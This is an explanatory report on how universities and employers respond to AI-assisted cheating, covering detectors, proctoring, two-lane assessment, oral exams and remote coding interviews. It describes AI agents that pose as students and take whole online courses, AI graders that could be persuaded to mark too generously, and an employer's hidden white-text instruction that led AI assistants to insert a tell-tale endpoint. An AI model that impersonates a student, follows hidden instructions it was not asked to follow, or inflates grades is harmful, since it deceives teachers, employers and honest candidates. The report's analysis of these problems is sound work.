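| 300 | 80% | 240 | 7 | 60 | 3% |
| 300 | 30% | 90 | 7 | 210 | 7% |
| 30 | 80% | 24 | 10 | 6 | 29% |

The last row shows a class in which few students cheat. The detector is as good as in the first row, but nearly three in ten of its flags fall on innocent students. A university doesn't know which row applies to it, because it doesn't know how many scripts AI wrote.

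In the second row, the detector leaves 903 scripts unflagged, and AI wrote 210 of them (23%). The lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a student wrote the script.

A flag in the first row is right 97% of the time, but that figure assumes a 1% error rate averaged over many writers, and the rate for a particular student may be much higher. If the detector wrongly flags writing in her style 25% of the time, as Fast-DetectGPT did with the unedited manuscripts, the chance that AI wrote her flagged script is only 58%. A flag on a second essay would add little evidence, because she wrote both in the same style. She also has no way to rebut the result, because a detector doesn't show her anything comparable to the copied passage that a plagiarism checker shows, which a student can explain or dispute.

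The flags can support an estimate of AI use across the whole class. If 24.7% of scripts are flagged, the department can subtract the 1% error rate and divide by 79 points, the difference between the 80% catch rate and the error rate, to get 30%. If editing had cut the catch rate to 30% but the department still assumed 80%, it would get 11% for the same class, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. It can still help the department decide which papers to move into an exam hall, without accusing any individual.

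Australia's ABC News reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university said that the total was substantially overstated, but also that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. A dismissal doesn't prove that the student was innocent, but it does mean that the student went through an investigation that didn't establish misconduct. UA.News notes that Turnitin advises universities in its documentation not to rely on its score alone when they take action against a student.

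### What remote proctoring can see

Remote proctoring comes in layers, and a university can buy some without the others.

At the start of a remotely proctored test, the student holds an identity card up to her webcam, and software or a person compares it with her face. This confirms who began the test but doesn't show who answers the later questions.

A locked browser then stops her from opening other websites or programs, and often from copying and pasting, but only on that computer.

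Screen recording keeps a copy of what the computer displays, so a reviewer can see a forbidden window if one appears in the recording.

In remote proctoring, a camera and microphone pick up the test-taker's face, part of the room and any sounds that reach the desk. Software flags moments when the test-taker looks away, leaves the frame or talks, or when a second person appears. It detects only behaviour, so it can also flag an honest person who stares at the ceiling to think.

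Finally, a person watches live or later reviews the clips the software flagged. The reviewer can judge whether a glance looks innocent, but sees only what the equipment recorded and may never open a file if the software flagged nothing in it.

These methods miss help that never touches the computer or enters the camera's view. In FE News' *The Rise of ‘Invisible Cheating’*, James Gupta, who runs the exam-software company Synap, lists second devices, wearable technology and hidden overlays (programs that show answers on the student's screen but stay out of the recording) as ways to cheat. Remote job interviewers have the same problem. Gupta argues that more invigilators and more surveillance cannot fix it. His business gives him an interest in promoting an alternative, but the argument doesn't depend on his word, since a camera can't record what is behind it.

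Controlled tests of proctoring are rare. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands ran one in 2021 with Proctorio, a widely used system. Thirty students sat an exam, six of whom had been asked to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who checked the recordings independently caught one. The researchers put the software's ability to detect cheating at close to zero, but six cases are too few to support that. A system that catches 39% of cheats would still miss all six about one time in twenty. However, those six students had no AI assistant, and a student who only needs to glance at an answer for a few seconds should be harder to spot than one who has to look things up.

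### Agents that take the course

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, such as clicking through a website. In an online course, an agent can log in as the student, play the recorded lectures, take the quizzes, write the papers and chat with classmates about the reading. A New York Times report of August 2026, reprinted in The Indian Express as *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*, describes instructors across the United States who suspect this is happening in their courses. More than half of American college students took at least one online class last year, up from about a third in 2019, and in many of those classes students never meet the professor, even by video.

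The reporters asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly to write a paper for a student, and none of them refused. That test covers essays and doesn't show how often an agent completes a whole course. The rest of the evidence is what instructors noticed. Kathryn Kysar, who teaches at a community college, had students who did very badly on a first punctuation test and soon afterwards submitted work full of correct semicolons. She now requires in-person midterm and final exams in some classes.

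The companies that run course platforms said that they could look for signals such as the time a student spends on a task, but several said that no method is sure to block agents. Blackboard has bought an app that learns how each student types. Its chief of staff, Jason Weaver, said that customers were making clear that academic integrity had never been under more pressure. Some educators asked for agents to identify themselves inside courses. Perplexity, which makes an AI-powered browser, replied that such a rule "would put the student’s privacy and security at risk". Google and OpenAI didn't answer questions about agents that pose as students, though both said in written statements that they were working with educators. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Perplexity over copyright.)

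Online lecturers could once assume that if someone had watched every lecture and posted every week, a person had at least been there. AI agents undermine that assumption, and text detectors don't help with multiple-choice quizzes, which contain no prose. According to the James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* (2026), Canvas, which half of North American students use, now offers professors an agent that writes marking criteria and grades work. Agents could therefore both take a course and mark it.

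### Deterrence and privacy

Cheap, imperfect checks can still deter people from using AI. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied made applicants sign a statement that they had not used generative AI but didn't screen any essays, and more than half of the 2025 applicants apparently broke the rule. The fear of accusation that students reported in HEPI's survey also suggests that checks can deter people.

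Repeated checks also strengthen a deterrent. If a detector catches only 30% of AI-written essays and its results are independent, a student who pastes in five has an 83% chance of being flagged at least once. A humanizer that cuts the catch rate to 4% reduces that chance to 18%. The deterrent is therefore strong against careless cheats but weak against anyone who pays for evasion software. Honest students also have reason to worry, because at a 1% false-positive rate, a student who submits five essays has a 5% chance of being flagged at least once.

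*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for training and responsible use instead of outright bans, and for common institutional policies so that individual instructors don't have to improvise. Karr and colleagues would accept a detector score only alongside drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work. The explanation is the most useful of these because it can show whether the student understands the essay, which no detector measures.

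Proctoring has a similar defence. A locked browser and a camera stop students from searching for answers on impulse and make outside help harder to arrange. Nobody has good figures for how many students this deters.

Proctoring raises more serious privacy objections than detectors do, because it films students in their homes, along with anyone who walks past. Gupta notes that European data-protection law requires a university to have legitimate grounds for it, and that the EU's AI Act requires automated exam monitoring to be transparent, keep records and allow human oversight. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include exam monitoring, until December 2027. Detectors raise a smaller privacy problem, since a lecturer who uploads an essay gives a student's work to an outside company. Karr and colleagues advise universities to check privacy law first.

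### Two bodies that moved away from them

Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), advises universities to emphasise redesigning assessment "rather than investing primarily in detection mechanisms". The advice appears in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) and remains in a web version of June 2026. Future Campus' *From Compass to Map* (2025), an introduction to the guidance, goes further and calls detection of student AI use "not viable".

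In the 2026 tests, the best detectors caught nearly all AI essays written from a plain prompt, so "not viable" is too strong for a student who pastes in one of those. It is fair for TEQSA's purpose, because Australian universities must assure that graduates have met their course's learning outcomes, and a tool that a determined student can evade can't provide that assurance. The guidance is advice and doesn't ban detectors.

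The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accountancy body with over 250,000 members, introduced remote exams during the Covid pandemic and has since restricted them. From 4 November 2025 it stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams in countries where it has exam centres, and from March 2026 it moved its fixed-session exams into centres as well. It says on its student help page that it will not bring remote exams back for the foreseeable future. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that safeguards for online invigilation could no longer keep pace with cheating methods, particularly those that use AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*.

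ACCA gives no figures for how much cheating it found, so its decision is evidence of what an examiner with a lot to lose believes, not of how often remote exams fail. The change was easier for ACCA than it would be for an online university, because the vast majority of ACCA's students already sat their exams in centres. The law firm Kingsley Napley wrote in *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) that students with medical needs could still sit exams remotely, but ACCA's page offers them adjustments inside the centres instead. ACCA does make an exception for students in countries where it has no centre, who still take the exams at home under remote invigilation. It argues that having fewer remote exams to watch will help it keep them secure.

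## Supervised, oral and two-lane exams at universities

A university that stops relying on detection can tell students which help is allowed, or it can change the task so that students gain nothing by ignoring the instructions. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu call the first approach discursive change and the second structural change. Duke Kunshan University quotes their definition, in which discursive changes depend on "student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance". In an article on the South African site Stuff, they give the example of a take-home essay. Telling students that they may use AI only to edit the essay is a discursive change, while replacing it with several writing tasks in class, where a teacher sees the work develop, is a structural one.

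### The case against relying on rules

Many universities label each assignment with a level of permitted AI use, often in traffic-light colours. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari reviewed, 31 define such categories. Corbin and colleagues object that a label changes nothing about the assignment. A student writing a "no AI" essay at home can use the same assistant as before, and the marker still can't reliably tell whether she did. Barba and Stegner (2026), in *The Conversational Exam*, call this an enforcement illusion.

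Students also misunderstand rules or skip them. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* cites research by Corbin and others that found widespread confusion about acceptable use, with students working out their own private codes. Ansari reports that 74% of students at one UK business school did not complete a compulsory declaration of AI use on their coursework cover sheets. An honest answer may have felt risky, but the declaration takes only a minute to fill in. Students may be even less likely to follow a ban on assistants, since writing an essay without one takes days.

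Changing the format of an assessment is not enough if students still work unsupervised. The Open University tested AI answers to 59 questions across 17 types of assessment, and the answers to 58 passed, according to FE News' *Five years of the Assessment Innovation Fund*. Training helped markers catch more AI work, but they also wrongly suspected more genuine students.

Ansari describes a compulsory undergraduate course, with 1,066 students over five years, that replaced its take-home exam with a supervised one in 2025 and kept the content, grading and examiner the same. The failure rate was 18.4% that year, up from between 2.1% and 5.7% in each of the previous four years. If the 2025 class was as able as the earlier ones, at least one in eight of its students failed the supervised exam but would have passed the take-home one. Some of them may have failed because they didn't have their notes.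 The study reports the link between supervision and failure as an association because other things changed at the same time.

### Replies to the argument

Carrigan (2026) defends rules on his blog, arguing that they start conversations about AI in which shared norms can form, and that clear expectations let a university run more precise misconduct cases. The first point is sound, and Corbin and colleagues could accept it, since a rule can teach students something even if it doesn't make the mark secure. The second is weaker for take-home work, because even with a precise rule, the university needs evidence that somebody broke it.

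The researcher Curtis, whose argument Ansari summarises, makes a more direct challenge. Curtis would keep supervised tasks and tasks with free use of AI, but add a third category for work that permits limited AI use. A history lecturer, for example, might reasonably want students to find sources with an assistant and then write the essay themselves. Curtis would enforce the limit with several kinds of evidence, including detectors, but detectors are especially poor at this job. In Karr and colleagues' tests, Pangram flagged most of the abstracts that a model had only polished, so it could not have separated students who stayed within the limit from those who exceeded it. Ansari would allow a limited-AI rule only alongside a supervised or oral check.

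Bellamy (2025), in *Bridging the Two-Lane approach and the AI Assessment Scale*, argues that universities can combine a graded scale of AI use with a division into secured and open tasks. This works as long as everyone treats the scale as advice about how to learn and no one takes a mark for unsupervised work as proof that a student kept to a particular level of the scale.

### Two lanes

Danny Liu, who co-wrote *Talk is cheap* with two others, developed the division into secured and open tasks with Adam Bridgeman at the University of Sydney. Slides from the university set out which rules a teacher may impose in each lane.

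| Rule about AI | Secure lane | Open lane |
|---|---|---|
| Students may use AI freely | Allowed | Allowed |
| Students may use AI within limits | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Students may not use AI | Allowed | Not allowed |

Teachers may therefore restrict AI only where they can enforce the restriction. They can also allow AI in the secure lane, by letting students use an assistant in a supervised room. Sydney lists 13 types of secure assessment and 16 types of open assessment.

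The University of Bath adopted the two-lane scheme in September 2026, replacing its Type A (no AI), Type B (some AI) and Type C (compulsory AI) categories. The closed lane covers timed, invigilated, in-person tests, such as exams and laboratory practicals, according to the university's *The Two-Lane Approach to GenAI Assessment Categorisation* (2023), which it has since updated. The open lane covers remote open-book exams and all coursework, including work that used to be Type A. Any test in which students could feasibly use an AI tool counts as open, whatever its instructions. The university also asks staff to stop listing permitted and forbidden uses for open-lane work, according to its *Teaching and assessing in the Two-Lane framework* (2026). Students can still commit plagiarism, fabrication or collusion with an assistant's help, but misusing AI isn't an offence in itself.

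Bath's closed lane is narrower than Sydney's secure lane because it excludes AI altogether. For example, a supervised exam in which students may ask an AI assistant to explain an error message would fit Sydney's lane but not Bath's.

According to the University of Bath's *A question you have probably already asked yourself*, a task belongs in the closed lane unless students can demonstrate the intended learning outcomes regardless of the tools available. Suppose an accounting degree promises that graduates can find errors in a small company's books. An essay about auditing, written at home, doesn't show that a student can do this. The department could set a supervised exercise with a ledger, or question each student about an audit she did as coursework.

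A university doesn't have to supervise assessment in every module. Sydney's plan has staff map the learning outcomes of each degree programme to its assessments, to find any outcome that students meet only in open work, and then redesign the assessments. A degree with eight outcomes and 24 modules could test each outcome twice under supervision, using 16 tasks, and leave some modules entirely open.

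The map can still fail if the university averages marks. Suppose coursework counts for 60% of a module and an exam for 40%. A student who gets 70 for a coursework essay that her AI assistant wrote already has 42 marks out of 100. If the pass mark is 40, she could hand in a blank exam paper and still pass the module. A supervised task protects the degree only if students have to pass it separately, or if the examiners judge each outcome on the supervised evidence.

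Relabelling alone doesn't secure anything either. Bath told staff that an essay which used to forbid AI is now an open task, which it effectively always was. But nothing secures the learning outcome until the department adds a closed task for it, and Bath warns staff that it can make only limited changes to assessments during the year.

The University of Auckland has also adopted the two-lane approach, after its Senate endorsed it in November 2025, and every course there must now state the lane of each assessment, according to *Two Lanes, One Question*, from the Auckland University Students' Association.

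### Marking critiques and drafts

Teachers often try to make open-lane work more informative by asking for something other than a finished answer. Some ask students to criticise an AI answer. Islam and Roelleke did so in their online database exam, where the "sourced answer" came from the web or an AI tool. They divided 18 points equally among six parts:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
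| An extract of up to 100 words from the sourced answer | 3 |
| A full-screen screenshot as evidence of the source | 3 |
| The student's own answer | 3 |
| How it differs from the sourced answer | 3 |
| What the student learned | 3 |
| A rating of the sourced answer, with a reason | 3 |

Six of the 18 points are for finding and documenting an answer, and the other twelve should be for knowledge of databases. In one example, the sourced answer treats a data source, its owner and its provider as one item, and a good student separates them and explains why.

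But a student can also paste the first answer back into an assistant and ask for a better version, a list of three differences and a rating out of five. She can even ask for a flawed first answer, which is easier to improve and critique. The screenshot proves that she used a tool for the first part, but not that she did the rest without one.

Other teachers mark how students produced their work. In Times Higher Education's *‘Focus on process, not end product’ in AI-era assessments* (2026), a Bristol pro-vice-chancellor advises that students focus on learning from their mistakes instead of producing AI-polished work. Bath suggests looking at plans, notebooks, drafts and versions of code, and asks staff where false starts could count as evidence of learning.

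Ansari gives the example of a 500-word essay on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of social learning. Students would hand in a research question, a search strategy, notes on their sources, a plan, a draft, the final essay and a reflection. A student could fake this by asking an assistant for the finished essay first, then for a rougher draft with a weaker second paragraph, the plan behind it, some plausible dead ends in the search and a reflection on what she found difficult. If her teacher checks the document's editing history, she can type the drafts in over several evenings.

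Drafts help honest students get feedback and give examiners something to ask about. Ansari therefore recommends following the open essay with a short oral defence, in which students explain particular choices they made.

### What teachers report doing

Many computing teachers have reached the same conclusion. Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Four Years of GenAI*, surveyed 56 educators in 17 countries who teach undergraduate computing or related subjects. Of these, 84% had started or increased their use of oral exams or interviews, and none had reduced it. The survey also covered 24 people who hire software engineers, who also reported a move towards live tests.

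| Type of assessment | Educators who began or increased it |
|---|---|
| Oral exams and interviews | 84% |
| In-class or supervised work | 66% |
| Reflection or justification | 65% |
| Process-based assessment | 42% |
| Group work | 37% |

Some of the 84% probably haven't held an oral exam yet, because the question about particular formats covered changes that educators had made or were considering, and only 78% of the same educators said they had changed their assessments at all. Mahmoud and colleagues recruited through their own networks and social media, and more than half of the educators worked in Canada or the United Arab Emirates. The survey therefore can't show how common oral exams are in universities generally.

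The survey is more useful for understanding the teachers' reasons. Only 30% felt they could often or always detect AI-written code. Nearly nine in ten agreed that students submit AI-generated work they don't understand, but 71% would accept AI-written code from a student who fully understood it. Teachers who hold both views have a good reason to question students in person.

### The conversational exam

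Barba and Stegner devised their exam for an engineering course at George Washington University in the United States, in which students write code to solve mathematical problems. Barba had previously welcomed AI assistants into the course. Students pasted the homework questions into the assistants and resubmitted the answers until the automatic marker accepted them. Attendance and learning both slumped.

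There were 58 students, which is a lot for an oral exam. The staff examined them in groups of five or six, in ten half-hour sessions over two days.

Most of the work was preparation. Barba and Stegner wrote 30 basic questions and 30 harder ones, with some help from AI tools. For each question they prepared a sheet with the expected solution, a hint, a harder follow-up, an easier substitute and a marking grid, so that nobody had to invent questions on the spot. Students got written guidance and a practice activity in which pairs answered questions from Google's Gemini while writing code.

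In the exam, the students sit around one table with their own laptops and share their full screens in a video call. After a short warm-up, the first student draws a basic question from a paper bag and reads it aloud. An assistant turns over a sand timer and puts the student's screen on a projector. She has two minutes to write the code and explain what she is doing while the others watch.

In one question, the student must give a matrix, a small grid of numbers, that multiplies a point's horizontal position by four and halves its vertical position, then apply it to the point (5, 20). If she quickly gets (20, 10), the instructor asks which matrix would undo the change. If she gets stuck, the instructor reminds her that only the numbers on the diagonal matter. If that doesn't help, the instructor asks her only to write the point in code. When everyone has answered, the students draw from the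 bag of harder questions and have three minutes each.

Students can use their notes, the documentation and the internet. They may also ask an AI tool to explain an error message, the documentation or a concept from their notes, but not to write code or suggest how to begin. The staff can enforce this because they see the screens. One instructor asks the questions, the other fills in the grid and watches for forbidden use, and the assistant keeps time.

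The ten sessions took 15 hours of staff time, or about 16 minutes per student. Individual half-hour exams with two examiners would have taken 58 hours. Neither figure includes preparation, which Barba and Stegner suggest starting two to three weeks ahead.

The examiners marked each answer from 1 to 4 on technical skill, conceptual understanding, and problem-solving and communication, then weighted the first two at 40 points each and the third at 20. Because the lowest mark is 1, a student who can do almost nothing still gets 25 out of 100, while one rated "proficient" on everything gets 75. The class averaged about 80 across two exams, slightly above proficient.

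Barba and Stegner say that it was clear who had engaged with the course, and that live coding with an explanation cannot be faked. They base this on their own impression, had no comparison group, and report no figures on whether a second marker would have given the same grades. Questions could also leak between sessions, because each came up about twice on average. That matters little, since a student who has learned to answer and explain 60 short questions has learned much of the course.

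Some students who answered badly were very frustrated and called the random questions unfair. The staff found it harder to arrange extra time for disabled students. At first they discreetly watched these students for a minute or two longer, to keep their circumstances private from the group. One student complained because they preferred to have the extra time granted openly. For the second exam, the staff asked each student entitled to extra time to agree to a visibly different timer.

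### An exam run by a voice agent

Staff time is the main obstacle to oral exams. At New York University's business school, Panos Ipeirotis tried to remove it by using a voice agent, an AI program that listens and speaks. He had noticed that students who handed in good written work often could not explain it when he questioned them in class. The agent examined 36 students on a course about managing AI products, asking each about their own project and then about a case from the course. The exams lasted 25 minutes on average and, by his account, cost about $15 in total, or 42 cents per student.

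Three AI models then graded the transcripts. At first their grades differed widely, with Google's Gemini averaging about 17 out of 20 and Anthropic's Claude about 13. After each model had seen the others' grades and reasons, the grades came much closer together, mostly because Gemini lowered its own. This agreement is limited evidence that the grades were right, because graders who can see each other's marks can agree on wrong ones. A better test would compare the models' grades with those of experienced human examiners who had graded the same transcripts independently.

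The agent also sometimes examined badly. It asked several questions at once, reworded a question when a student asked it to repeat one, and interrupted students when they paused to think. Some students found its voice intimidating. It was supposed to choose cases at random but kept choosing the same one. Most of these faults can be fixed. For example, a program outside the model can pick the case.

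An AI examiner can question a whole class in the same week without fatigue. It leaves a transcript that a person can check, and students can practise with it as often as they like. But if students take the exam alone, they could use AI to cheat, which the oral exam was meant to prevent. A second assistant could listen to the questions and display answers for the student to read out, and an examiner that receives only audio could not detect this. Holding the exam in a supervised room would address the problem at a fraction of the cost of human examiners, since one invigilator could watch many students. A person would still need to check the grades, because speech recognition may mishear people with unfamiliar accents and a confident student might persuade the model to grade too generously.

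### How far to trust an oral mark

An oral exam can be secure and still measure candidates poorly, because it covers few topics and the mark depends on the examiner. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between candidates. It runs from 0, when marks are pure luck, to 1.

Val Wass and colleagues estimated the reliability of the oral part of the British exam for membership of the Royal College of General Practitioners. In 1998 nearly 900 doctors took two 20-minute orals, with five topics and a pair of examiners in each. The reliability of the marks was about 0.65, below the 0.8 the researchers wanted. Pass-or-fail decisions were more reliable, at about 0.85. Four orals instead of two would have raised the reliability of the marks to about 0.78.

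Under a standard formula, if a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The doctors answered on ten topics, so a test with two questions is a fifth as long. With r = 0.65 and k = 0.2, the formula gives 0.27. For four questions, the total in Barba and Stegner's two exams, it gives 0.43.

Those are not estimates for the engineering course. Its marks are probably more reliable than those of an exam on doctors' professional judgement, because its questions cover a narrow subject and often have one right answer. But the calculation shows why a few minutes of questions can expose a student who understands nothing and still rank the rest of the class unfairly. Interviews that decide more important matters, as Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI researchers, need enough questions to reduce the effect of luck.

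Oral exams also make people nervous. Mark Huxham and colleagues randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions either aloud or in writing. The students who spoke got clearly higher marks, and the researchers found no sign that any particular group of students did worse by speaking. Students tended to feel more nervous about oral tests, although many thought them more useful. In the New York exam, more than 80% of the students who answered a survey found the voice agent more stressful than a written exam, but about 70% agreed that it tested their understanding. Barba and Stegner think that examining students in groups calms them, but they didn't measure this, and some people would surely find it worse to fail in front of five classmates.

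The effect on second-language speakers is less clear. Huxham's sample was too small to rule out a modest disadvantage for a minority within it. Ansari warns that oral tests can disadvantage non-native speakers and describes the paradox that a university may drop detectors partly to protect these students and then adopt a format that penalises their speech. In the engineering exam, for example, a student who understands the mathematics but explains it haltingly might lose 5 points by dropping one level on communication, and another 10 by dropping one level on conceptual understanding because the examiner misses what she means.

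HEPI's *What generative AI reveals about assessment reform in higher education* warns that merely replacing written work with presentations can reproduce the old problems. Ansari notes that open question time after a presentation gives inconsistent evidence unless examiners plan the questions, tie them to the learning outcomes and ask them consistently. Examiners can also give different students different tests of the same reasoning. For example, a student whose understanding of her audit can't be judged fairly in conversation could work through a new case on paper under supervision.

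## Remote coding interviews

Employers also question people live, but software companies now often do so over video, with the candidate alone at home. In a typical coding interview, she has 30 to 50 minutes to solve a short programming puzzle in a shared editor while explaining her steps to one of the company's engineers. One popular puzzle is to sort a list that contains only the numbers 0, 1 and 2. She may never need to do that at work, but the company uses the puzzle to predict how well she would do other tasks, such as finding a fault in a payment system she didn't write.

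### What the puzzle was meant to predict

The company infers from a good solution that the candidate can break down an unfamiliar problem, write correct code and explain it, and from those abilities that she will be useful on a team. Either inference can be wrong. In *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines*, Brown and Vaishampayan (2025) describe how Google rejected Max Howell, who had created a tool for installing software that over 90% of its engineers used, after he failed to invert a binary tree, a standard puzzle, on a whiteboard. Brown and Vaishampayan argue that software companies hire mostly on intuition, and that solving problems in front of an employer makes people anxious and lowers their performance.

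Psychologists who study hiring in general have better evidence. Romaniuk (2026) reports in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* that a widely cited meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, ranked structured interviews and work samples among the strongest predictors of job performance. In a structured interview, every candidate gets comparable questions and the interviewers score the answers against standards agreed beforehand. Later researchers found that the older figures overcorrected for range restriction, which arises because employers see the job performance only of the people they hired. Structured interviews still rank highly after the revision, but this evidence doesn't show that sorting puzzles predict who will be a good engineer. Romaniuk also analysed 945 public practice questions and found that most of the knowledge they test could plausibly come up in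 an ordinary software project, which is a much weaker claim than that the questions predict job performance.

The live puzzle was still a usable proxy before AI assistants, mainly because cheating was hard. A candidate looking up an answer had to find, read and adapt it while an engineer watched her type and asked what she was doing. A friend feeding her answers off camera had to be a good programmer. The main loophole was memorisation, because many interviewers take their puzzles from LeetCode, a public collection of practice problems. But learning the solutions took a lot of work, and the candidate had to recognise which one fitted the question, so even a memorised answer was some evidence of ability. An AI assistant that reads the question and displays the code within seconds removes these obstacles.

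### Thirty-two candidates who cheated on purpose

Mroczka's *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?* describes an experiment run around the start of 2024 by interviewing.io, a company that offers practice interviews for software engineers. The candidates were users of the site who had at least four years' experience, were looking for senior jobs, and thought they could cheat without getting caught. The company told them to rely on ChatGPT rather than their own skill. The interviewers thought the study was about how predictable their decisions were.

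One group of interviewers asked LeetCode puzzles word for word. Another modified them, for example by asking candidates to sort a list of four different numbers instead of three. A third group wrote its own questions. The company ran 37 interviews and discarded five, either because the candidate hadn't really used ChatGPT or because a supposedly new question was a version of an old puzzle.

| Type of question | Interviews | Passes | Pass rate |
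|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode puzzle, word for word | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| LeetCode puzzle, modified | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Newly written question | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| All candidates using ChatGPT | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| Ordinary practice interviews on the site | | | 53% |

Mroczka says candidates passed the word-for-word puzzles significantly more often than the site's usual 53%, but the experiment was too small to show that. Candidates with a 53% chance of passing would get eight or more passes in eleven interviews about one time in six by luck alone. The low pass rate on new questions is a little firmer, since three or fewer passes in twelve would happen only about one time in twenty. But the usual 53% comes mostly from LeetCode-style questions, and nobody tried the new questions on honest candidates, so those questions may have been harder for everyone.

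No interviewer reported a suspicion of cheating, although the survey afterwards gave them several chances. Nearly three-quarters were confident in their decision, and one thought the candidate was good enough to become an interviewer on the site. When a candidate stumbled over an answer copied from ChatGPT, the interviewer put it down to lack of practice. The calls were audio-only, so the interviewers couldn't see the candidates' eyes moving, and Mroczka accepts that a camera and a real job at stake would make cheating harder. The candidates were also experienced engineers, some of whom might have passed honestly. A beginner reading out the same answers would probably have raised suspicion more often.

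Nobody appears to have published a replication, and the experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Mroczka's advice that employers should write their own questions rests on what ChatGPT couldn't do in 2024, so it is the part most likely to be out of date. There is some later evidence for it, though. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) gave a widely used hiring questionnaire to leading models and found that their answers were significantly inconsistent with the company's reference solutions. But a mismatch with an answer key doesn't show how a human interviewer would have judged them.

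### How many candidates cheat

*The Pulse #146* (Orosz, September 2025) reported a survey of 63 interviewers from interviewing.io's network, 52 of whom worked at large technology companies. Of the interviewers at large companies, 81% had suspected a candidate of using AI to cheat and 31% had caught one. *How is AI changing interview processes?*, by interviewing.io's founder, Lerner, gives almost the same percentages but counts 67 responses.

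These percentages are shares of interviewers, not of candidates. An engineer who has interviewed 200 people and had doubts about one counts toward the 81%. If only 2% of candidates cheated and interviewers always noticed, 80% of interviewers would have met at least one cheat after 80 interviews each. So the survey fits with cheating being rare, but also with cheating being very common and mostly unnoticed, as it was in the experiment. Interviewers also seem unsure of their own judgement. Only 27% of the hiring professionals whom Mahmoud and colleagues surveyed were very or extremely confident that their interviews could distinguish real skill from AI-assisted work.

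Reports from individual companies are better evidence that cheating happens, though not of how often. Orosz (2025), in *Tech hiring*, describes a clear false pass at a company with about 200 engineers, which dismissed a senior data engineer after two weeks. The engineer's manager had become suspicious and, on a video call, asked the engineer to keep their hands in view and give an opinion of the team's use of a scheduling system the engineer claimed to know well. The engineer had no coherent answer, and then admitted to lying on their CV and using three AI tools in the interview, including ChatGPT's voice mode on a phone just out of the camera's view. After warning its interviewers, the company flagged 5 of its next 50 applicants as almost certainly using AI.

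Herval Freire, head of engineering at the startup maestro.dev, hid a trap for AI assistants in a take-home task. He preferred candidates not to use AI but allowed it if they said where. In white text on a white page, he instructed AI assistants to create an extra web address that returned the text "uh-oh". Of about 20 promising candidates, four finished the task. All four programs contained the extra address, although three of the candidates had said they used no AI. A human programmer had no reason to write that address, so its presence is far stronger evidence than an interviewer's impression or a detector's score, but the result covers only four applicants to one company.

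The largest figure comes from Fabric, a vendor that sells AI-run interviews with built-in cheating detection. *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) reports that Fabric flagged 38.5% of 19,368 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026, including 48% of interviews for technical jobs and 12% for sales jobs. Fabric's software combines signals such as eye movements, response times and typing patterns into a probability of cheating, and flags anything above 40%. If those probabilities are accurate, a candidate flagged at 41% probably did not cheat.

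Fabric publishes no false-positive rate with the figure, and there is no known outside check of its flags. It claims to detect 85% of cheating. If that is right and Fabric never flags an honest candidate, 45% of the candidates cheated. If it wrongly flags 20% of honest candidates, 28% cheated, and if it wrongly flags 30%, only 15% did. Fabric also reports that 61% of flagged candidates scored high enough to pass, which it takes as evidence that cheating works. But it advises employers to treat a perfect solution with no hesitation as suspicious, and an expert might produce one too, so skill could explain both the high score and the flag.

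Repetition has made the 38.5% figure look firmer than it is. A later Fabric post, *How Employers Are Trying to Fight Cheating During Interviews* (Vijayvergiya, 2026), describes the 38.5% as "Actually detected cheating", which a 40% threshold can't support. SHRM (2026), an American association for human-resources professionals, repeats the figure as the share of candidates who "showed signs of cheating". Fabric's accounts of the trend don't match either. One has cheating tripling between July and September 2025, while *State of Cheating in Interviews in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) has it rising from 15% in June to 35% in December.

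### Interviews in person

The most direct response is to interview candidates in person. By October 2025, Google had finished a pilot of in-person interviews at its largest engineering sites, according to Lerner. Candidates would have two interviews by video and then three or four in person, and Google planned to extend this to all its software engineering jobs within months. According to heise's *Cheating with AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Cisco is also asking for face-to-face interviews more often. The head of one technology recruiting firm estimated that a third of the firm's clients now request them, up from about 5% a year earlier.

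The main objection to in-person interviews is cost. The company that dismissed its data engineer expected to pay $1,500 to $2,000 in travel and accommodation for each candidate it brought in, and it might also start to prefer local candidates. One Meta interviewer in the interviewing.io survey called Meta's attempt to return to in-person interviews a total failure, although more than half of the Meta interviewers expected them to come back. Orosz expects that even companies that bring candidates in will probably keep the early screening rounds remote, so a strong candidate could still lose her place to someone who cheated in the first round.

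Interviewing in person makes cheating harder but doesn't change the questions. If sorting puzzles predict job performance poorly over video, they will also do so in a meeting room, and candidates who perform badly with an audience will still perform badly. After AI-assisted cheating broke its coding rounds in 2025, Cisco's ThousandEyes business instead moved to take-home tasks that test thinking as well as output, according to Hatch (2026), an engineering manager there, in *Ghosts in the Interview Loop and Avoiding AI Taylorism*. Many startups, however, have dropped take-home tasks because candidates can paste them into an AI tool.

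### Harder and stranger questions

No interviewer at a large company in the survey said their employer had abandoned algorithmic questions, but 58% had changed the kind they ask, and 21% said they had made them harder. A Meta interviewer now writes longer problem descriptions with more complicated setups. Interviewers at Google use unfamiliar terminology or questions with several solutions, and one at Microsoft picks problems to which AI models tend to give oddly specific wrong answers.

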